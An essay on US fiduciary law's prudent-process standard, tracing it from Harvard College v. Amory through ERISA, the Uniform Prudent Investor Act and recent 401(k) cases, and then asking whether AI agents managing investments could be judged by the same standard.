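# Prudent-process standards in fiduciary law as a basis for judging AI agents

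## Why investment law judges care rather than results

A fiduciary is a person whom the law requires to act for someone else's benefit, such as the trustee of a family trust or the manager of a workplace pension plan. Both invest money for beneficiaries, who are usually called participants in a pension plan. When beneficiaries challenge an investment, a US court mainly examines what the fiduciary investigated and weighed when choosing it, and whether the decision followed from that work. The investment's later performance does not decide the case. A test of this kind is called a prudent-process standard.

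A trustee may buy shares today for a child who will need the money in twenty years. Whether that was the right choice will become clear only much later, if at all, but the beneficiary or a court may have to judge it long before then. Waiting does not fully solve the problem, because some reckless investments make money and some sensible ones lose it.

Beneficiaries need some form of review because they depend on a person they do not control. In a trust, a settlor transfers property to a trustee, who manages it for the beneficiaries. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2017), in *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk*, explain that this arrangement is attractive because the settlor can postpone decisions and leave them to someone who will see how markets and family circumstances change. But nobody can write complete instructions in advance, and a trustee with wide powers can misuse them. Early trust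 law limited this risk by keeping the trustee's powers narrow. Modern law grants broad powers and holds the trustee to two primary duties, loyalty and prudence. Lesser duties, such as keeping records and informing beneficiaries of significant developments, specify what those two require in particular circumstances.

### Prudence and loyalty

The duty of prudence requires a fiduciary to act with the care, skill and diligence that a prudent person would use in the same position, and the duty of loyalty requires the fiduciary to act in the beneficiary's interest and not their own. Congress took both duties from trust law when it wrote the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on private workplace pension and benefit plans. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called them the most prominent of the standards Congress borrowed and cited a separate subparagraph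 of the statute for each.

A careful process does not cure disloyalty. The official comments to the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994 (UPIA), the model law on trust investment, give an example, which the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995) reprints. A trustee puts trust money into a second mortgage on land that the trustee owns. Older law often barred trusts from second mortgages. UPIA dropped such bans, so the loan might be a sensible investment, but it is still wrongful because the trustee is dealing with himself. An independent appraisal and a thorough credit check would not answer this objection, because they would show that the loan was sound, not whose interest the trustee was serving.

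There is also a practical reason to keep the duties of prudence and loyalty separate. Prudence lets a fiduciary choose among several reasonable investments, and that freedom is tolerable only if the fiduciary is choosing for the beneficiary. A trustee with a private stake can pick whichever reasonable option pays the trustee best, then document a strong case for it. In the drafters' view, a fiduciary who sacrifices the beneficiaries' interests also cannot be prudent in investing for them, however diligent the research. A trustee can be disloyal without personal gain, for example by selling trust property in order to benefit the buyer. For pension plans, the Department of Labor reads the statute as forbidding fiduciaries to subordinate participants' retirement income to unrelated objectives.

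### Harvard College v. Amory and the rule that followed

American lawyers trace the prudence standard to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's 1830 decision in *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory*. A man had left $50,000 in trust, mainly to support his wife, with the capital to pass afterwards to the college and the hospital. His will let the trustees lend the money or buy "safe and productive stock" according to their best judgment. In 1824 they chose manufacturing and insurance shares. The fund later lost value, and the two institutions asked the court to make the surviving trustee make up the loss.

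Their lawyers argued that such shares were unsafe because the principal was at risk. Justice Putnam replied that the same was true of everything else a trustee might buy. Bank shares, which the will expressly allowed, could lose their whole value. Government credit had sunk at the end of the last war. The value of land fluctuated, and a title could fail even after careful investigation. "Do what you will, the capital is at hazard," he wrote. If any investment can lose money, a loss alone cannot prove that the trustee did wrong. Putnam therefore defined the duty by conduct. A trustee must act faithfully, use sound discretion, and "observe how men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their own affairs".

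Under that formula, a court measures the trustee against a hypothetical prudent man. The trustee should copy how that man invests money permanently, not how he speculates, and should consider the "probable income" and the "probable safety" of the capital. Both are forecasts, which a trustee can make well or badly on the day of the decision.

The case shows what is wrong with judging by results, because the same choice would have looked like a success in 1825 and a failure a few years later. One of the manufacturing stocks had risen 20 percent by December 1825. The court remarked that if the institutions had appealed when a probate judge first approved the selection, a higher court would probably have ruled before the fund as a whole fell. Putnam was also concerned that no prudent man would take the job if trustees had to make good every loss.

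The decision also rested on narrower grounds. The will gave the trustees so much discretion that the court would have held them liable only for gross neglect or wilful mismanagement, and the probate decree, which nobody had appealed, was final. The court therefore did not strictly need the famous sentence to decide the dispute. Much of that sentence's authority comes from the later statutes that copied it.

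For a long time, most states did not follow the Amory standard. As Schanzenbach and Sitkoff recount, English judges responded to the South Sea Bubble, the share collapse of 1720, by settling on a list of proper trust investments, mostly government bonds and first mortgages. Many American states enacted similar lists. Most replaced them with the Amory standard only in the mid-1900s, after the American Bankers Association sponsored a model law. Even then, courts turned rulings on particular facts into general prohibitions, treating whole classes of investment as "speculative" and therefore inherently imprudent.

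Courts also judged each investment separately. Under the old rule, if a trustee spread a fund over twenty companies and one failed, beneficiaries could sue over that one holding, and the trustee could not defend it as a sensible small part of a balanced portfolio. Each additional risky holding added another chance of liability, so the rule discouraged diversification, which means spreading money across investments that do not rise and fall together.

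It also invited hindsight. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff cite *In re Chamberlain's Estate*, a 1931 New Jersey case about a man who died in August 1929, two months before the stock market crash. The court declared that it was "common knowledge" when he died that a crash was almost sure to come. It thought the executors should have sold his shares at once, and it took the loss into account when it set their pay. This reasoning is hard to credit, because few people would have been paying August's prices if the public had really been so certain.

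### ERISA and the 1979 regulation

Congress wrote its own version of the standard into section 404(a)(1)(B) of ERISA. A fiduciary must act with the "care, skill, prudence, and diligence" that a prudent man would use "under the circumstances then prevailing". The words "then prevailing" require a court to judge a decision by the circumstances at the time it was made. ERISA also replaces Amory's comparator, a sensible owner looking after his own money, with someone "acting in a like capacity and familiar with such matters", so a pension manager who knows little about investing cannot plead inexperience. This person is also running "an enterprise of a like character and with like aims", so the comparison has to fit the plan. Neighboring subparagraphs cover loyalty, diversification and compliance with the plan's own documents.

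The statute left open what a fiduciary has to do. Under a regulation the Labor Department issued in 1979, a fiduciary satisfies the duty of prudence in an investment decision if the fiduciary has given "appropriate consideration" to the relevant facts and circumstances and has "acted accordingly". The Department of Labor (2026) restated these two conditions when it proposed a further rule on choosing investments for retirement accounts.

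Under the first condition, the relevant facts are those the fiduciary "knows or should know" matter to the investment, including its role in the portfolio. Because the standard includes what the fiduciary should know, one who never looked cannot rely on ignorance. The Code of Federal Regulations (1998) requires the fiduciary to determine that the investment is reasonably designed, as part of the portfolio, to further the purposes of the plan, weighing the risk of loss against the opportunity for gain. In some circumstances the fiduciary must also consider diversification, whether the plan will have cash when it needs to pay benefits, and whether the projected return fits the plan's funding goals.

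The second condition requires the fiduciary to act on the analysis. A fiduciary who commissions a careful study and then ignores its findings has considered the facts but has not "acted accordingly." The regulation does not define that phrase. The 2026 proposal would illustrate it with examples but leave the 1979 text unchanged. Neither condition refers to the investment's eventual return.

### The Uniform Prudent Investor Act

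UPIA brought the decisive change for private trusts. By 2006 every state had adopted it or a similar statute, according to Schanzenbach and Sitkoff. The core of the standard, in Section 2, requires a trustee to invest "as a prudent investor would", using reasonable care, skill and caution, in light of the trust's purposes, terms and circumstances. A court must evaluate each investment "not in isolation" but as part of the whole portfolio, and ask whether it belongs to a strategy whose risk and return suit that trust.

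This reversed the old rule, and the drafters took their reasons from financial economics. Some risks carry a higher expected return, because investors demand one before they will put money into a start-up instead of an established business. Owning too few stocks adds risk without raising the expected return, because an investor can remove that risk by buying others. During the 1973 oil embargo, international oil shares fell while domestic oil and coal companies gained, so a broader portfolio would have reduced the losses of an investor who held only international oil. Section 3 requires diversification unless special circumstances make the trust better off without it. Under this approach, no investment is prudent or imprudent in the abstract. The drafters contrasted a trust that supports an elderly widow of modest means with one that accumulates money for a rich young heir, who can tolerate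 far more risk.

Section 2 also requires a trustee to make a reasonable effort to verify relevant facts. The comments in the Maine Legislature's reprint cite *Estate of Collins*, a California case in which trustees lent money against undeveloped land without having it appraised and accepted an unaudited financial statement. The court held them liable for the losses. A trustee with special skills must also use them, so a court compares a bank with prudent professionals and an inexperienced relative with prudent amateurs.

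Section 8 bars hindsight by making compliance depend on the "facts and circumstances existing at the time of a trustee's decision or action". The drafters commented that "Trustees are not insurers" and described the standard as *ex ante* (judged by what was known beforehand) rather than *ex post* (judged by what happened afterwards). The New Hampshire General Court's *Reviewing Compliance* makes this even plainer. Under it, courts judge the trustee's conduct, not the return, and failure to match a financial index is not evidence of a breach.

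Results are still relevant, because the duty includes monitoring investments as well as choosing them. A fall in price in March cannot make a January purchase imprudent, but a careful trustee may need to look into it in April. A court would then judge the trustee's response as a new decision, based on the facts in April. The Supreme Court took the same view of pension plans in *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), describing a continuing duty to monitor investments and remove imprudent ones.

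After the financial crisis of 2008, some scholars argued that the new rule had encouraged trustees to invest too heavily in shares. They proposed a return to approved lists or to safe harbors, sets of steps that trustees could follow to be presumed to have met their duty. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff tested this criticism with data from bank trust departments. Shareholdings rose after states adopted the rule, but not at the banks whose trusts were smallest on average, which is roughly what one would expect if trustees were matching risk to each trust's ability to bear it. The evidence is indirect, because the data covered whole banks and trust size was used as a rough measure of risk tolerance, but it suggests that a standard without fixed limits can still influence what trustees do.

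### Carrying the standard over to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions for a user, such as trading or buying, without approval of each step. A program that only recommends a fund and leaves the purchase to a person is not an AI agent. Trust lawyers use "agent" differently, and in UPIA it means whoever takes on a task that a trustee delegates.

As with a human trustee, somebody has to judge, before the results are in, whether an AI agent managing someone's savings acted properly. It is unclear whether a prudent-process standard could govern AI agents and, if so, what records a court or regulator would need to apply it. A human trustee can produce minutes and answer questions under oath, but a reviewer of an agent's trade may have only the data that someone chose to save and whatever text the system wrote while working.

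There are three main views on the first question. Under the first, a reviewer should apply the standard to the agent's own decisions and check whether it gathered the relevant facts, weighed them and acted accordingly. Under the second, the duty belongs to the person or firm that delegates the task to the agent. Palkowski argues along these lines in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* that UPIA probably permits trustees to delegate investment to AI if they select the system carefully, define its authority and keep reviewing it. The third view would judge agents by their results instead of their process, or impose strict liability, under which whoever is responsible for an agent pays for the harm it causes even if nobody was careless.

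## How courts decide whether a process was prudent

A court reconstructs a fiduciary's process from minutes, consultants' reports, emails and testimony. Judge Motz (2014), writing for the Fourth Circuit in *Richard Tatum v. RJR Pension Investment Committee*, asked whether the fiduciaries had used appropriate methods to investigate the investment and had followed a reasoned decision-making process.

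Courts have no uniform checklist, but they have credited fiduciaries for hiring outside lawyers or financial experts, appointing an independent fiduciary, holding meetings to oversee an investment, or repeatedly asking for reports on its performance. Motz thought the standard fairly easy to meet for fiduciaries who do the necessary work. Good intentions are not enough (her court had earlier ruled out "a pure heart and an empty head"), but fiduciaries who investigate an investment properly before acting usually pass.

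### Investigation, advice and monitoring

Fiduciaries must conduct their own investigation, even when a consultant does most of the research. Judge Bibas (2026), in *In re Quest Diagnostics ERISA Litigation*, took this rule from *In re Unisys*, a 1996 Third Circuit decision. Fiduciaries must review the data a consultant has gathered, assess what it means and supplement it where necessary. They may not accept an investment simply because a rating agency rated it highly. Meeting an adviser and asking a few questions is not enough either, because the questions may miss the main risk.

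Most committees rely on experts, and the Ninth Circuit set conditions for doing so in *Howard v. Shay* (1996). The fiduciaries of an employee stock plan had sold the plan's shares to a company insider at a price based on an accounting firm's valuation. The court held that a fiduciary who relies on an expert must investigate the expert's qualifications, supply complete and accurate information, and make sure that relying on the advice is reasonably justified in the circumstances. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because a well-qualified appraiser with accurate information can still make an unrealistic assumption. The fiduciary has to read the report closely enough to notice this, but doesn't have to be able to redo the valuation. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law that Bibas quotes, treats professional advice as "significant evidence"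 of prudence but not as a complete defense.

In *Tibble*, the 2015 case on the continuing duty to monitor, participants complained that their plan offered retail-class mutual funds when cheaper institutional shares of the same funds were available. The plan had added some of the funds more than six years before the lawsuit, and the lower courts ruled that it was too late to challenge them. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that failing to remove an imprudent fund can be a new breach with its own time limit.

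In *Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022), a lower court had dismissed complaints about expensive funds because participants could choose cheap ones in the same plan. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning, since offering good funds does not excuse keeping bad ones. But it also told courts to "give due regard to the range of reasonable judgments a fiduciary may make". Two careful committees can study the same fund and disagree about it, so a court does not ask which fund it would have picked, and plaintiffs cannot win merely by pointing to a better one.

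### In re Quest Diagnostics

The Third Circuit applied these rules on June 22, 2026 to a committee that had done a reasonable but imperfect job. The committee sets the menu of investments for the 401(k) plan at Quest Diagnostics, a clinical laboratory company. Employees save part of their pay in the plan and choose investments from the menu. Employees sued over two of the investments on it.

The Fidelity Freedom Funds are target-date funds, which follow a schedule, called a glide path, for moving savers' money from shares into safer assets as retirement approaches. The Invesco Global Real Estate Fund mainly holds real estate investment trusts. The plaintiffs said that both investments had performed badly and that Quest should have removed them. They also said Quest had made matters worse by making the Freedom Funds the default for employees who did not choose a fund.

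The district court granted Quest summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no reasonable factfinder could side with the plaintiffs, even with the evidence read in their favor. The Third Circuit affirmed, using a two-step test. The court first asks whether the fiduciary's process was prudent. If it was, the plaintiffs lose, whatever the returns. If it was not, they can recover only if a hypothetical prudent investor would have made a different decision.

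To assess the process itself, Bibas drew three questions from *Unisys*:

- Did the committee review its advisers' data and seek more if it needed more?
- Did it understand the basis for the opinions it relied on?
- Was its process otherwise reasonable in the circumstances?

The committee met every quarter, took annual training and hired two investment consultants. One of them, Mercer, reported on the Freedom Funds from 2014 to 2016. Fidelity had increased the funds' stock allocation in 2014, which can be dangerous for people close to retirement, because they may have to sell soon after a crash. Mercer had doubts about the quality of the underlying funds but did not find strong evidence for replacing them. According to its models, the new glide path offered more upside and made almost no difference to the expected and worst cases, because Quest's employees tended to leave their money invested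 after they retired.

The committee examined Mercer's advice rather than simply accepting it. In 2016 it commissioned a comparison with other target-date funds. It met with Fidelity, weighed active funds against index funds, considered different glide paths, and asked Mercer to review the options again in 2019. The Invesco fund's returns worried the committee, which put the fund on a watch list in 2017, met with Invesco's representatives and examined alternatives. It kept the fund because it was more conservative than some competitors and offered protection in falling markets. After another review in 2019, the fund remained on both the menu and the watch list.

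The plaintiffs found weaknesses in this record. Mercer had recommended considering better target-date funds, and the committee may not have fully discussed that recommendation. Bibas replied that an incomplete discussion would not make the process imprudent, and that blindly following Mercer might itself have been a breach. In any case, Mercer had recommended only that the committee investigate, which it did.

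A Fidelity representative had also written in an email that "the committee does not typically review my materials". Bibas called this a bad fact for Quest but only a "scintilla of evidence", too little to justify a trial. That seems right on this record, because the email concerned materials from the company selling the funds, and the committee had an independent consultant's reports on the same funds.

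Two Quest committee members, testifying six to eight years after the events, could not remember the details of Mercer's methodology. In *Unisys*, the Third Circuit had sent a case back for further consideration when fiduciaries could not recall whether they had considered a critical issue, but the court in the Quest case regarded the members' forgetfulness as natural. The question was whether the committee as a whole had understood the methodology at the time, and Mercer's 2016 presentation had explained the reasons for it.

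The plaintiffs also cited the plan's investment policy statements, which listed reasons the committee might lose confidence in a fund. ERISA requires fiduciaries to follow plan documents, so the plaintiffs argued that the committee had to act once those reasons were present. But the statements said that the committee "may" remove a fund and that no single factor was decisive, so the court did not have to decide whether a mandatory policy would have bound the committee.

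The funds' returns were too ordinary to suggest neglect. By mid-2014, six of the thirteen Freedom Funds had matched or beaten their benchmarks over three years, and by the end of that year the funds ranked at the median of their category. Bibas left open whether poor returns alone could ever prove a bad process, but said they would have to be severe and sustained. He said there would be "chaos" if committees had to drop every below-average fund.

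On the third question, the court treated the committee's changes elsewhere on the menu, such as replacing one fund with a cheaper one, as a sign that the committee followed accepted practice. The court in *Spence v. American Airlines* (2025) also decided the prudence claim based on industry practice.

This standard is lenient, but a careless committee could not have met it. Quest's committee had a reason for keeping each fund and documents from the time to support it. The plaintiffs' expert never rebutted the main reason for keeping the Invesco fund.

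### Poor returns as evidence: Anderson v. Intel

The Quest employees lost after discovery, the stage when each side gets access to the other's documents. Participants who are just starting a lawsuit usually have no minutes or consultants' reports to cite, so they often ask the court to infer from the investment's returns that something was wrong with the process. In *Anderson v. Intel*, the Supreme Court has to decide when that inference is strong enough for a case to continue.

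A federal complaint must ordinarily contain enough facts to make its claim plausible. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court to Examine ERISA Pleading Standards* (2026) explains that some courts have required plaintiffs who rely on poor performance to identify a "meaningful benchmark", an investment with similar aims, risks and potential rewards. These courts dismiss the claim before discovery if the plaintiff doesn't identify one.

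*ERISA Meaningful Benchmark Rule* (Poindexter, 2026) describes the disputed investments. After the 2008 financial crisis, Intel's retirement plans put large amounts into hedge funds, private equity and commodities to reduce volatility and limit losses. By the end of 2013, these investments made up nearly 37 percent of one fund, the Global Diversified Fund. In bad years, Intel's funds did better than funds that held more shares, but they fell behind during the long rise in share prices that followed.

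The workers compared the Intel funds with ordinary mutual funds and published target-date indexes. The Ninth Circuit ruled in May 2025 that these were poor comparisons because the other funds and indexes consisted mostly of shares and did not have Intel's goal of reducing risk. The workers replied that Intel's approach was so unusual that no meaningful benchmark existed. The court thought this confused the objective with the means. Many funds try to reduce risk, even if few use Intel's particular mixture of hedge funds and private equity.

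The ruling required a benchmark only from plaintiffs who ask a court to infer a bad process from bad performance. Judge Berzon stressed in a concurrence that plaintiffs can also rely on other circumstantial facts that point to a flawed process (summarized in Sidley's *ERISA Litigation Update*, 2026). A Sixth Circuit panel went further in *Johnson v. Parker-Hannifin*, holding 2–1 that a benchmark may help a complaint but is not necessary.

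The Intel workers argued before the Supreme Court that judges had invented the benchmark requirement. Bloomberg Law's *Intel Workers Savage 401(k) Benchmark Rule in High Court Brief* (2026) reports their argument that it appears nowhere in ERISA and is a "poor proxy" for prudence. October Three's *Supreme Court grants certiorari in Intel hedge fund litigation* (2026) quotes the further objection that the rule prevents any relief when fiduciaries' conduct is so extreme that no close comparator exists. Bloomberg Law's *401(k) Benchmark Standard Creates Bad Incentives, Justices Told* (2026) reports that groups supporting the workers warned of perverse incentives. The rule could, for instance, make a committee harder to sue the further its investments departed from those of other committees.

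Intel's main argument is that the text of ERISA gives its hypothetical prudent person "like aims", so a plaintiff should have to compare like with like. Intel also argued that plans may legitimately pursue different strategies. PLANSPONSOR's *Intel Defends Investment Strategy in 'Meaningful Benchmark' Case Before SCOTUS* includes the line "ERISA embraces such variation; it does not punish it." The Labor Department, which has separately proposed a safe harbor for choosing plan investments, and the American Benefits Council, an employers' group, supported Intel. According to PLANADVISER's *DOL, American Benefits Council Back Intel in ERISA Case*, both argued that underperformance alone should not expose fiduciaries to litigation.

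Intel has the better argument about what raw returns can prove. A fund that holds a third of its money in assets meant to reduce risk will probably trail a fund full of shares when the market rises, however carefully its managers chose those assets, because the two funds follow different strategies. But the workers' complaint is partly that the strategy itself was imprudent, and a comparison with funds that made the same choice could not test that. The Ninth Circuit's distinction between objective and means helps by allowing a comparison with funds that sought lower risk by simpler methods. Someone who thinks the objective was wrong for workers decades from retirement would still need other evidence of a poor process, most of which is in the committee's files.

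The justices heard the case on October 6, 2026. Law360's *Justices Seem To Support End To Intel 401(k) Fund Suit* reported that they appeared likely to affirm the Ninth Circuit and that several indicated support for requiring meaningful comparisons. No decision had been reported by early December 2026.

### Poor returns as a loss: Tatum v. RJR

Results matter again once a court has found a breach, because ERISA makes fiduciaries pay only for losses "resulting from" the breach. This requirement, called loss causation, is hardest to apply when a fiduciary did almost no analysis but made a choice that a careful person might also have made.

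In June 1999, RJR Nabisco separated its food business, Nabisco, from its tobacco business, R.J. Reynolds. Lawsuits against the tobacco company had been depressing Nabisco's share price, and the separation was supposed to help the price recover. The tobacco company's new 401(k) plan still held two funds that contained only Nabisco shares. Under the plan document, those funds would stay in the plan but be closed to new purchases.

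A working group of employees with no authority under the plan had already decided, in 30 to 60 minutes, to eliminate the funds. It chose to sell them about six months after the separation, but nobody could explain at trial why six months was appropriate. Members assumed, without checking, that the law would no longer exempt the funds from its diversification requirement. The company later sent employees a letter saying that regulations required the sale, which the manager who drafted it knew was false.

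Nabisco's shares fell sharply after the separation. When managers met in October to discuss the decline, they focused on whether employees who had already sold might sue the company. They did not hire an independent adviser, although most analysts were telling investors to hold or buy. Richard Tatum, an employee, asked the company to stop the sale a few days beforehand, but it went ahead on January 31, 2000.

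By the end of the year, the sale looked terribly timed. When the plan sold, shares of Nabisco Group Holdings had fallen 60 percent since the separation, to $8.62, and the other Nabisco stock had fallen 28 percent, to $30.18. In March the investor Carl Icahn made a takeover bid, which started a bidding war. In December, buyers paid about $30 a share for the first stock and $55 for the second, 247 percent and 82 percent more than the plan had received.

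Tatum sued in 2002 on behalf of the participants. The district court found that RJR had breached its duty of prudence but did not order it to pay, because a prudent fiduciary "could have" made the same decision after a proper investigation. In 2014 the Fourth Circuit agreed that RJR had breached its duty but reversed on causation. It held, by two votes to one, that RJR had to show that a prudent fiduciary "would have" made the same decision.

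The "could have" and "would have" tests can produce opposite results. Suppose that, after proper research, three in ten prudent fiduciaries would have sold on January 31 and seven would have waited. RJR would win under "could have", because selling was a reasonable option, but lose under "would have", because a prudent fiduciary would more likely have waited.

*Hughes* lets a fiduciary who has investigated choose anything within the range of reasonable judgments. Under the stricter test, a fiduciary who has not investigated must show that an investigation would probably have led to the same choice, which is harder than showing that the choice fell within that range. Motz thought that requiring proof only that an investigation could have led to the choice would make ERISA's liability provision "an empty shell". Judge Wilkinson, in dissent, called the distinction "semantics at its worst" and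 accused the majority of making a company pay for a prudent investment decision.

RJR relied on a separate opinion that Antonin Scalia, then an appeals court judge, wrote in *Fink v. National Savings & Trust* (1985). Scalia knew of no case in which a trustee had to pay for losses on objectively prudent investments chosen through "prayer, astrology or just blind luck". He wrote that the failure to investigate was a breach and might justify removing the trustee, but that it had not caused the loss. Motz accepted the point and said it fitted her test, since a lucky trustee avoids liability because research would have led to the same investment. She added that such luck is rare and that courts tend to hold fiduciaries liable when they find a breach and a loss.

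RJR was one of the exceptions. The district court applied the "would have" test and ruled for the company again, and the Fourth Circuit affirmed in April 2017. According to Midpage's summary, the district court weighed competing expert testimony and found that a prudent fiduciary would have sold when RJR did. The reasons included the risk of single-stock funds and the usefulness of the market price as an estimate of the shares' worth. The later takeover did not change this, because the question was what a prudent fiduciary would have done with the information available in January 2000.

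RJR therefore owed no damages for a sale it had barely considered. The outcome is defensible on causation, but the finding about the sale date is somewhat doubtful. RJR chose its timetable arbitrarily, yet the court concluded years later that a careful fiduciary would have sold at the same time. The court had to rely on experts' reconstructions because there was no analysis from 1999 to examine.

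### Who has to prove causation

The Fourth Circuit also had to decide who loses when the evidence is unclear. Plaintiffs normally must prove every part of their case. Motz applied an exception from trust law. Once a beneficiary has proved a breach and a related loss, the trustee must prove that the loss would have happened anyway. The Labor Department supported her approach at the time, arguing that the ordinary rule would unfairly favor a defendant a court had already found at fault.

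The Eleventh Circuit took the opposite view in *Pizarro v. Home Depot* (2024). Home Depot employees had challenged advisory fees and several funds in a plan worth more than $9 billion. The district court thought there was enough evidence for a trial on whether the company had prudently monitored the fees and three of the funds. But it ruled for Home Depot because the employees had not shown that any carelessness had cost the plan money. They had picked out short periods of poor returns and used unsuitable comparisons.

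The Eleventh Circuit affirmed, and the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2025) defended its reasoning that, because ERISA does not specify who must prove causation, the default rule should apply and plaintiffs should bear the burden. The brief found no clear consensus in trust law for shifting that burden to trustees. One argument for shifting it is that trustees generally know more than beneficiaries about what happened, but the Eleventh Circuit answered that ERISA narrows this gap by requiring plans to disclose information.

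Disclosure can show participants what their plan bought and what it charged, but not what a committee would have discovered through an investigation it never carried out. If plaintiffs bear the burden of proof, a committee that investigates nothing may benefit from the resulting lack of evidence. But it is easy in hindsight to find some investment that did better, and a careless committee should not be liable for every market loss that followed its mistake.

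The burden of proof also affects the choice between "could have" and "would have". The Eleventh Circuit thought the two tests are largely the same when plaintiffs bear the burden, because proving that a prudent fiduciary could not have made a decision also proves that one would not have made it. But if the words have the meanings Motz gave them, proving "would not have" does not prove "could not have", because a prudent fiduciary might have been able to choose a fund but unlikely to do so.

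The Department of Justice counted five circuits that shift the burden to fiduciaries and two that leave it with plaintiffs. PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication, lists the First, Second, Fourth, Fifth and Eighth Circuits as shifting it and the Tenth and Eleventh as leaving it with plaintiffs. An analysis on JD Supra, a legal news site, groups the Sixth, Seventh and Ninth with the Tenth and Eleventh, and leaves out the Second. The counts differ because some older decisions are ambiguous or addressed a slightly different question.

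The government supported shifting the burden in earlier cases, but it changed its position after a new administration took office and urged the Supreme Court to take the Home Depot case and settle the matter. Bloomberg Law's *Home Depot ERISA Loss Causation Case Dropped Without SCOTUS Look* (2026) reported that the employees dropped their suit days before the justices were due to consider it. The disagreement remains, so the same careless decision can lead to different outcomes in different parts of the country.

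English law leaves the burden of proof with the beneficiary, and *Nestle v. National Westminster Bank*, a Court of Appeal decision reported in 1993, shows how hard it can be to meet. The bank had managed a family trust that began in 1922 with about £54,000. When Georgina Nestle, the founder's granddaughter, became entitled to the fund in 1986, it was worth about £269,000. She argued that proper management would have made it worth more than £1 million. The judges sharply criticized the bank for misunderstanding its investment powers, not taking legal advice about them and failing to review the portfolio regularly. She still lost, because she could not prove that a prudent trustee's investment decisions would have left the fund better off.

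A fiduciary who has been loyal to the beneficiaries will therefore owe damages in only one of the four combinations of process and result.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good process** | No breach and no damages. The fiduciary must keep monitoring the investment. | No breach and no damages, as in *Quest*. The beneficiaries bear the loss, but poor returns may call for a new review. |
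| **Bad process** | A breach, but no loss to repay. A court can still order other remedies, including removal of the fiduciary. | A breach. The fiduciary owes damages if the breach caused the loss. In the Fourth Circuit, the fiduciary must prove that a prudent person would have made the same decision, as RJR did. In the Eleventh Circuit and in England, the beneficiary must prove causation, as Nestle could not. |

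## The view that an AI agent's own decisions should meet a prudence standard

On this view, a reviewer would examine an AI agent's trade much as the Third Circuit examined the work of Quest's committee. An agent that moved a retiree's savings into a fund without checking the fees would have acted imprudently, even if the fund later did well.

Courts have never needed to know much about a fiduciary's state of mind to apply the duty of prudence. They compare the fiduciary's conduct with a prudent person's, whatever the fiduciary intended. A reviewer who could find out what an AI agent did could judge it the same way, which would answer the objection that software cannot be careful or careless because it has no mind. If a court found the agent's decision careless, it could order the firm that deployed the agent to pay.

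### Objective standards for agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) start from the fact that liability often depends on what someone intended or knew. For instance, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do, so a company might escape such rules by letting a program act for it.

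The law already has two ways to judge conduct without examining a person's actual state of mind. It can ascribe an intention, as tort law does when it presumes that people intend the consequences of their acts, or it can apply an objective standard, as negligence law does when it compares conduct with that of a reasonable person. Ayres and Balkin would use both for AI. They think the main reason to examine a person's actual state of mind is to protect human freedom, which a program does not have. People who fear punishment for an innocent mistake may keep quiet about things they are entitled to say.

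They would require the same high level of care for fiduciary work whether a human or a program does it. They argue more generally that nobody should be able to reduce a duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. This is probably the best reason for examining the agent's own decisions. Suppose an employee of an advisory firm buys a fund for a client without reading its fee schedule. The firm is normally liable for the employee's carelessness, even if it hired and trained the employee well. If the firm replaces the employee with an AI agent and owes only a duty to choose the agent carefully, the client loses some protection and gains nothing in return. To keep the protection the same, a court has to ask whether the agent's purchase was careless.

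Ayres and Balkin do not go quite that far, because they insist that AI programs are not themselves the responsible actors. They see an objective standard for programs as a way to hold accountable the people who design, train and use them. They even reject the comparison with a human professional when a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. The law expects a journalist to investigate before publishing, but in their view language models do not work this way. They treat the model as a defectively designed product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care. A court that applied this reasoning to investments would examine how the developer trained and tested the agent, and might never examine the trade itself.

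That reasoning fits the chatbots they had in mind better than it fits an AI agent. An agent that can search company filings, request prices and compare funds does investigate before it buys, and a reviewer can ask whether it investigated enough. Their description of fiduciary law as demanding the "highest" care is also somewhat inaccurate, at least for investments. Prudence leaves a fiduciary a range of reasonable choices, and the duty of loyalty is much stricter.

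Holding an AI agent's decisions to a prudence standard does not require the law to recognize AI systems as persons. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) separate an AI system's legal status from who answers for its conduct, and propose factors for deciding when a particular legal rule should treat that conduct as intentional. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) answers the objection that a chatbot is a tool, like a hammer, and so owes no duties. Erickson argues that chatbots, unlike hammers, advise people, and that either way the fiduciary standard can bind the companies that design and deploy them.

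### Fiduciary duty as a criterion of alignment

Much of the work on AI assistants focuses on how the assistant treats its user. Lange (2026) examines the developer's role in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*. The developer decides how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes, and even someone who has relied on the assistant for months cannot check those decisions. Lange argues that a developer who designs an assistant to appear to act for its user has in effect undertaken to do so, and that fiduciary law can enforce this undertaking even if a contract disclaims it.

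The developer then owes the user four duties: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Good faith limits the purposes for which the developer may use its control, and candour requires it to tell users what they need to know to protect themselves. Even if a developer announces a change in advance and makes it for the users' own good, it can breach good faith by imposing a view of their welfare that they never agreed to.

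Lange's account of care is close to the prudent-process standard. It includes a duty to investigate. A fiduciary who could have learned something relevant but did not has breached that duty, even if every decision turns out to be correct. Lange applies this to harms that build up slowly, such as delusions that an assistant reinforces over weeks of conversation. The user may notice nothing wrong in any single exchange, but the developer can find the pattern in data from many users. A developer who never looks has breached the duty, whether or not anyone could have prevented the harm.

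This shows that a test of care can be applied to AI without waiting for results, but Lange applies it to the developer rather than the agent. The duties cover training, monitoring and revisions, and a separate deployer who controls some of these has the corresponding duties. Lange also focuses on how companies are organized internally rather than on individual lawsuits, so the paper is of little use to a court hearing a client's complaint about one bad trade.

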